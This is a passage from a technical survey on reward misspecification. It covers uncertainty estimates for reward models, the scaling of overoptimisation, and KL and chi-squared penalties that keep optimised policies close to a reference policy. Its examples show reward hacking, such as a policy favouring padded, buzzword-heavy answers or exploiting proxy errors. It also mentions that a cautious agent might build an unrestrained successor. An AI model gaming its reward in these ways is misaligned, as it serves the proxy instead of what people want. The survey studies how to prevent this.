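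Their safety theorem requires *L* to grow with the complexity of the event. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event doubles the required *L*. Simple disasters therefore take little caution to rule out, but complicated ones require an agent so cautious that it may hand over control very often. This agent is not computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether the balance between safety and performance is acceptable. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

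A good mentor may be expensive or unavailable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can decline to act and learns from experience only where it can guarantee that a mistake will not be catastrophic. The bound on its losses grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in its input, so the guarantee is most useful when a few numbers describe the situation, and a camera image has far too many. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps the mentor, and its agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

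### Missing candidates and missed opportunities

All these methods rely on having at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the three. Such a sum probably cannot favour dirt and targets while penalising both grass and lava by the right amounts. The robot may then be certain of a wrong reward, and planning for the worst of its candidates will not help, because all of them are wrong.

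Cohen and Hutter avoid this by allowing an enormous range of world-models, which also makes their agent impractical. A smaller set makes the computation possible but might not include the true model. This problem is severe for large reward models for language, because their developers cannot list the possible rewards and have to estimate the uncertainty indirectly.

The other limit is that a cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unknown lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may be unable to achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have, because doing so would be new.

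If the cell is harmless paving, the delivery robot's detour wastes a modest 4 points on every trip, or 4,000 points over a thousand deliveries. The robot never crosses the cell, so it never finds this out and keeps taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the best use of the remaining uncertainty will be to ask the designer about it, and a single answer about the cell would be enough here.

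## Finding where a reward model cannot be trusted

To act cautiously, a system needs an estimate of where its reward is unreliable. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce one for reward models trained on human judgements of text.

### Why a single score carries no warning

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new final layer. The network converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and the final layer, or *head*, combines them into one score. The simplest head computes a weighted sum. Because the network produces features for any text, the model also scores kinds of text that no judge ever compared.

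Suppose judges compared answers of 50 to 100 words and usually preferred the longer one. The head might learn to add 1 point for every 20 words. It would then give a 2,000-word answer 100 points for length, 95 more than a 100-word answer. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that 95-point lead into near certainty that people would prefer the longer answer, although no judge has seen an answer nearly that long.

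*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such a score can distort training. A language model writes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. A common training method subtracts the group's average, 9 here, from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. The padded answer ends up with +1.66 and the useful one with −0.15, so training makes the padded answer more likely and the useful one less likely.

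### Disagreement among judges and ignorance in the model

A prediction can be uncertain because judges disagree about an answer, or because the model has little data on answers of that kind. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, separates the two with a standard formula. Let *p* be the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. Several versions of the model may fit the training data, and each gives its own *p*. The total variance of the judge's choice is then

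$$\text{Var}(\text{choice}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The table applies it to two comparisons. In each, half the plausible models make one prediction and half make the other.

| Comparison | Predictions | Average prediction | Ignorance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar matter of taste | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
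| An unfamiliar kind of answer | 1% and 99% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the matter of taste and the unfamiliar answer, so it doesn't show whether people disagree or the model lacks data. Only a lack of data indicates an unanticipated input. A few more judgements would resolve the uncertainty about the unfamiliar answer, while more judgements on the matter of taste would only confirm that people are divided.

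Disagreement is common even on familiar material. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. A warning based on disagreement would therefore often be triggered by ordinary text, and it might still miss strange text. Some reward models predict a variance along with each score, but *RewardUQ* classes this as a measure of noise in the judgements. A small gap between two scores is no better as a warning, because the answers may just be about equally good.

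### Ways to estimate ignorance

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained separately on the same judgements. Their scores should agree where the judgements determine the reward, but tend to spread out elsewhere, because there they depend on arbitrary details of training such as the random starting weights. The standard deviation of the scores is used to estimate uncertainty about the reward.

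The ensemble members also need a common zero point, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not fix the overall level of reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if members have different levels, their scores for each answer can seem to conflict sharply even when the difference between the two answers' scores is the same for every member. A small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero fixes this.

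A *Bayesian last layer* keeps one network and treats only the weights of its head as uncertain. *RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty of an answer with features *z* as

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{comparisons}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers. The matrix *H* records how much the compared answers differed along each feature. The parameter λ sets how large the weights could plausibly be before any data arrive.

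Suppose the delivery robot describes each route by two features, the number of steps and the number of unfamiliar cells. Its training data consist of 99 comparisons between clips that differ by one step, and λ is 0.01, which corresponds to weights of around 10 in size. *H* then has an entry of 99.01 for steps and only 0.01 for unfamiliar cells. The predicted score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the long route and 10 for the short one. If the robot subtracts two standard deviations from the predicted scores of −7 for the long route and −3 for the short one, it gets about −8.4 and −23, so it takes the long route.

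The method works here because the strange cell has its own feature. If the network gave wet concrete the same features as paving, *u* would stay low, as with the frozen features in Brown and colleagues' lower bounds.

*Quantile prediction* replaces the single score with several values that divide the expected ratings into equally likely bins. Pan, Yang and colleagues combine it with *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out answers to set how many bins a reliable range needs. For each held-out answer, the procedure checks the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring bins, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. It records the number of bins in that block. If there are 99 held-out answers and the target is for 90% of ranges to contain the actual rating, it takes the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that is 8, the range for any new answer is its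 narrowest block of 8 neighbouring bins.

This range partly measures disagreement. The training loss compares the predicted quantiles with recorded ratings, so the model learns how much the ratings of similar answers vary. It is not trained to widen the range for an answer unlike any it has seen.

*Prediction error* is a more direct test for novelty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The second network should do worse on unusual answers, so they use its squared error as a penalty on the score. Earlier reinforcement learning researchers had instead used similar errors as a bonus, to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar states.

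| Method | What it computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | Spread of the members' scores | Training and running every member |
| Several heads on one network | Spread of the heads' scores | A few small extra layers |
| Bayesian last layer | Uncertainty in the weights that an answer's features use | One matrix calculation per answer |
| Quantiles with conformal calibration | Width of a calibrated range | Numerical ratings and a held-out set |
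| Prediction error on features | Error in imitating the reward model's features | A second network and two more passes per answer |

### Turning a range of scores into one number

An optimiser still needs a single number for each answer. Coste and colleagues tried three rules for ensembles: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula for the effective reward:

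$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

*E* is the expectation over the plausible scores *r*. The formula follows from supposing that an adversary can replace the estimated probabilities of these scores with worse ones, subject to a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The adversary's best choice multiplies each score's probability by *e*^(−*r*/β) and rescales the results to total 1, which moves weight towards the low scores. A larger β penalizes this shift more heavily.

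Two answers can each have an average score of 5 across an ensemble. Half the ensemble gives answer A 4 points and half gives it 6, while answer B gets 0 from one half and 10 from the other.

| β | A, exact | B, exact | A, average minus variance/2β | B, average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 3.80 | 4.95 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 0.69 | 4.50 | −7.50 |
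| Close to 0 | 4 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

With a very large β, the formula gives the average and the two answers tie. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score, 4 for A and 0 for B. For values in between, it penalises B more because B's scores are further apart.

The variance rule is exact when the plausible scores follow a bell curve. Here they do not, so at β = 1 the rule gives B a score of −7.5, far below any ensemble member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an illustration where eight of ten models give a suspect answer a high score and two give it a low one. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, which have too little information to estimate the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five members.

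Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient that already penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, which leaves one fewer number to tune. But the coefficients serve different purposes, and the researchers acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

The mathematics can justify either a penalty or a bonus for uncertainty. If the derivation starts from Bayesian inference instead of an adversary, both minus signs become plus signs, and uncertainty raises the effective reward. The argument for the penalty is that optimisation selects for answers the reward model overrates.

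No rule for combining an ensemble's scores can correct an error that all its members share. If every member gives a bad answer 10 points, for example, the effective reward is 10 for every value of β.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble contained five models that started from the same pretrained network but differed in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data.

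One test used best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* answers (up to 12,500 in this test) and the system returns the one with the highest score. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when some labels were wrong. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average.

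Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models at each size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

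Two reward models from different pretraining runs stopped agreeing when they were used to select the best answer. Each model scored 16 answers, and their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement further.

Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top-scoring answers higher scores than models from other runs did, and this gap remained at larger sizes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is good, and an ensemble built from one pretrained network, like those of Coste and colleagues, tends to underestimate its uncertainty. Ensembles with different pretraining generalised better, and both kinds beat single models, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times.

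Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, a long reply fails to answer the question, yet every member of an ensemble rates it above average. Optimisation amplified such errors. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality, while assistants overused stock formats. Changing the random seed does not remove a misleading pattern from the preference data.

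The members of ensembles that use less compute share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one network of 1.3 billion parameters and reduced the decline in true reward that a single model produced. But all three heads use the same features, so if those features misrepresent an answer, all three scores may be wrong in the same way.

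### Comparing the estimators

*RewardUQ* compared four methods on the same data: 20 small heads on one network, 8 sets of lightweight add-on weights, 20 random dropout masks (which switch off part of the features), and a Bayesian last layer. The models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets, which ranged from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons.

Each method gave every answer a range of scores. The study counted a prediction as confident if the two answers' ranges did not overlap. Its main measure rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 60 of those. It scores 0.58 if it is confident about 5 of its 20 mistakes, and 0.16 if it is confident about all 20.

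The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small heads on one dataset. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed improved greatly when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons, whereas most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

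These results show how well the methods work on a fixed benchmark. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning so that other parts of training would not obscure the comparison. It therefore does not show which method's estimates would remain reliable once a policy is trained to seek high scores.

Pan, Yang and colleagues reported similar offline tests of their calibrated quantiles. For each method, they selected the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in human ratings the method's predictions explained. A perfect predictor would score 1.

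| Method | Helpfulness | Overall quality | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Calibrated quantiles | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The quantiles scored slightly higher than the best alternative on all three datasets. Since each method chose its own half, a higher score may reflect an easier selection of answers as well as better predictions.

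Pan, Yang and colleagues intend to use the ranges during training, so that answers with wide ranges have less influence on the policy. If real differences within a group have a variance of 4 and the noise in one answer's score has a variance of 36, that answer keeps 4/(4 + 36), or 10%, of its usual influence. They claim in their abstract that this reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for prediction on test answers.

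### A penalty for novelty in best-of-N selection

Yu and colleagues tested their method under optimisation pressure. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the researchers checked whether the selected answer was correct. They trained the imitating network only on answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, so the two other benchmarks, one of harder mathematics and one of varied reasoning tasks, were unfamiliar to it. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

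| Benchmark | Reward model only | Novelty penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. The reward model had become so misleading on the reasoning tasks that using it to choose among 512 answers gave a correct one only 1.7% of the time.

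The choice of features also matters. When the second network imitated a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9% on school mathematics. A larger imitating network reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it could also reproduce unusual features.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution contained a reasoning mistake, but it also lacked the answer format the prompt required, and Yu and colleagues think the missing format is probably what made it look unusual. A wrong solution in the usual format might have received almost no penalty.

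### Where the guarantees stop

A theorem guarantees that conformal calibration's range contains the true rating at least 90% of the time, provided the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones. Under that condition, the new answer's bin count is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The guarantee holds however poor the reward model is, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

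The 90% guarantee is an average across answers, but optimisation favours answers with high scores. Suppose the range lies entirely above the true rating for 5% of answers. A batch of 100 independent answers then has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of these, and selecting the highest score, or even the highest lower bound, favours these overrated answers. Selection can therefore break the guarantee even before the policy changes. Reinforcement learning also shifts the policy towards answers that differ from the calibration set. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the ranges less reliable.

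They also prove that, with enough data, the range is reliable for nearly every individual answer and not just on average. This guarantee requires the predicted quantiles to approach the true ones, which no amount of data ensures for a kind of answer missing from the data.

The theorem for the novelty penalty compares it with ordinary best-of-*N* selection. It treats answers as points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and both rewards as weighted sums of features. The learned reward is correct on some features and wrong on the rest, and the true reward depends only on those it gets right. Let *s* be the size of the learned reward's spurious part relative to the true reward. Ordinary selection then loses this fraction of the best achievable reward, for any *N*:

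$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The loss is 29% if the spurious part is as large as the true reward, and 68% if it is three times as large. With a suitable penalty, the expected loss stays below a fixed amount while the best achievable reward keeps growing with *N*, so the lost fraction shrinks towards zero. It may shrink slowly, because that reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *N*.

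Yu and colleagues describe this setting as a simplified abstraction. Its most important assumption is that everything people care about lies in features the reward model already scores correctly. Under that assumption, unusual features can only mislead, and avoiding them does little harm. In practice, an unusual answer may be unusually good, or may affect something people value that the model has not learned.

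A familiar answer can also affect a value nobody specified. In the earlier flowerpot example, the robot's short route knocks over a flowerpot behind the wall, but the judges see only the number of steps. Every member of an ensemble trained on those judgements would prefer the short route. A Bayesian last layer would have plenty of data on step counts, the ratings would vary little, and a network that imitates features would have seen the route many times. Every uncertainty estimate would therefore be low, even though the score would be 10 points too high.

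## Keeping optimisation close to known behaviour

Developers can also limit how far optimisation moves the system away from a *reference policy*, a way of behaving that people already know and accept. This safeguard can work even when every uncertainty estimate is low. For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For the delivery robot, it could be the habits of human couriers.

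Such a limit helps because optimisation searches out inputs that the learned reward overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the learned score is the true reward plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, an answer with a given score has this true reward on average:

$$\text{expected true reward} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

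If the true values and the errors have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 points are error. A longer search finds answers with higher scores and larger errors.

In this simple case the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. The true reward can fall if the errors get worse in unusual answers, as with the reward model that kept adding points for length far beyond that of any answer the judges had compared. Optimising for high scores then leads the system into unanticipated states even when the prompts are ordinary.

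### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this decline with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stood in for the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

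They measured distance from the starting policy by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the optimised policy gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the starting policy. For best-of-*n* selection, they took the divergence to be log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

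$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β the later decline. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold reward under best-of-*n* peaks at half the distance at which the gain has fallen back to zero, and under reinforcement learning at about 37% of that distance.

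Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

The gold reward declined more slowly with larger proxy models. Training the proxies on more comparisons generally helped too, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a safe divergence limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

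Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Their design leaves out a second source of error, since human judges can also prefer answers that are not what people want. This error would add to the gap they measured.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also described how often the trained policies' answers beat human-written ones. Yu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics.

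Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experimental design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a divergence limit of *K*, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

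$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they give no information about any others. The best a system can do is pick the best relevant answer it has information about, and the expected maximum of many bell-curve draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

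If every answer is relevant to every prompt, so that *p* = 1, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this ceiling on improvement by only about 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. If a developer allows more divergence than the logarithm of the relevant data justifies, they get no further guaranteed gain and risk overoptimisation.

In the experiments, the highest gold reward reached with each dataset closely followed the square root of the logarithm of *M*. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square-root form. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with full reinforcement learning.

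### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. A model with a very small average error can still lead to a large loss after optimisation, because the optimised policy may concentrate on the few cases where the error is large.

Suppose the delivery robot has records of 1,000 trips. On 999 of them it took the long route, and on one it took the short route across wet concrete. The reward model gives the concrete the same score as ordinary paving.

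| Route | Share of data | Learned reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.9% | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Short | 0.1% | −3 | −23 | 20 |

The average error on the training data is 0.001 × 20, or 0.02 points per trip. A test on 100 similar trips would have about a 90% chance of missing the error. But a robot that maximises the learned reward takes the short route every time. Its regret is 16 points per trip, and its average error is 20 points, a thousand times the average on the training data.

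Average error does limit regret if the data covers every option well enough. For a single choice among options that each make up at least a share *m* of the data, an average error of ε limits the regret to

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

To prefer the wrong option, the robot must overrate it, underrate the best option, or both, by a total of at least the regret. Each error has a weight of at least *m* in the average, so *m* times the regret cannot exceed ε. In the example, the limit on regret is 0.02/0.001, or 20 points, and the actual regret is 16.

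The condition is hard to meet when there are many options. With a million options, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 point requires an average error below a millionth of a point. If an option is missing from the data, *m* is zero and no average error, however small, guarantees low regret. Cross and colleagues use the same weakness to construct catastrophic proxies, since an error in a single state barely affects a proxy's overall accuracy.

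Developers can instead limit how much the policy changes. If the new policy chooses each option at most *C* times as often as it was chosen in the data, the learned reward's average error under that policy is at most *C*ε. With *C* = 10, the robot can take the short route on at most 1% of trips, so the average error is at most 0.2. If the new policy's learned reward is no lower than that of the behaviour in the data, its true reward can be lower by at most (*C* + 1)ε, or 0.22 points. This limit protects the robot against doing much worse than before, but does not bring it close to the best possible policy.

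### Penalising KL divergence

The standard method for language models subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the learned reward:

$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Hahami and colleagues give the solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The coefficient β now sets the strength of the penalty. In the delivery example, the learned reward scores the short route 4 points higher, so the penalised policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking that route by *e*^(4/β). The results below assume that the reference policy matches the training records.

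| β | Trips by the short route | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | −7.12 |
| 1 | 5.2% | −7.83 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −19.0 |
| 0.25 | More than 99.9% | −23.0 |

The penalty works well at β = 1 and fails at β = 0.5, and inspecting the learned reward would not reveal the difference. Even a strong penalty can fail if the error is larger. With β at 10, the robot would still take the short route on 96% of trips if the reward model gave that route 100 points more than the long one.

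Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

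One can build such a policy by choosing a very high threshold *t* and raising the probability of scoring above it to *c*/*t*. These rare answers then add at least about *c* points to the average. The table shows the KL divergence that results from adding 10 points this way, first for a heavy tail where the reference probability of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*², then for a lighter tail where it is *e*^(−*t*).

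| Threshold *t* | New share of answers above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

As the threshold rises, the penalty shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 with the light tail. Extremely high scores are so improbable under the light-tailed reference policy that producing them even occasionally incurs a large penalty.

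If the extreme scores are errors, the policy gives almost the same answers as before and its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, their theorem establishes only that a policy can earn a huge learned reward without any improvement in its true reward.

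Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For example, an answer's length could affect both its quality and the error in its score.

Capping the divergence does not solve the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Making a rare exploit more extreme can raise the average score without increasing the divergence. Once that score is large, lowering the quality of the answers reduces it only slightly.

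To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but an average reward only about 0.02 points higher.

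Those two models therefore showed little sign of heavy tails, but the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Future reward sources could also have heavier tails. A developer can prevent this failure by using a reward with an upper limit, because no answer can then score arbitrarily high.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a reward that tracks the true one under that behaviour, as average speed tracks commuting time in normal traffic.

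They make this precise using the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward over the reference policy's states and actions is *r*, where *r* is greater than zero. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same definition to choose the set of rewards it guards against.

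The definition allows any error, however large, in states that the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the *chi-squared divergence* between occupancy measures. For a policy with occupancy measure μ, compared with the reference measure μ_ref, it is

$$\chi^2 = E_\mu\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

If a policy spends all its time in a state where the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time, and both act the same way there, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages concentration on rare states much more strongly than the KL penalty does.

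Let *G*_true and *G*_proxy be a policy's gains over the reference policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from rescaling both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most that standard deviation times the square root of χ². Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's gain and dividing by *r* gives a lower bound on the true gain.

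With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence rises to 4 and the proxy gain stays the same, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The theorem does not guarantee that any policy has a positive minimum. Using it also requires an estimate of *r*, which depends on the true reward. People could estimate *r* by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but only for behaviour they can judge.

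Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why penalising changes in actions may be too weak. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at each step of turning onto a lawn that it never leaves. Its choices at each step look almost normal, but after 100 steps it has a 63% chance of being on the lawn. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure accounts for this accumulated effect. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because there are no later states to reach.

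They tested the penalties in five environments. Three were the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from earlier work on faulty proxies. In their insulin task, though, the true reward concerned the patient's health and the proxy emphasised cost. The fourth was a language model with a learned reward, scored by a larger reward model. The fifth was a grid environment in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

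The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
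| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the reference policy every time. Penalising changes in actions prevented most of the damage but gave no clear improvement in the epidemic and insulin simulations. The full occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all four environments where it differed from a penalty on actions.

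The case for chi-squared over KL is less clear. For the language model, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. In the epidemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. Changing what the penalty measures appears to have mattered more than switching between KL and chi-squared.

These results are also for the best coefficient. A developer who cannot measure the true reward cannot identify it directly, although the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

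### Quantilisers

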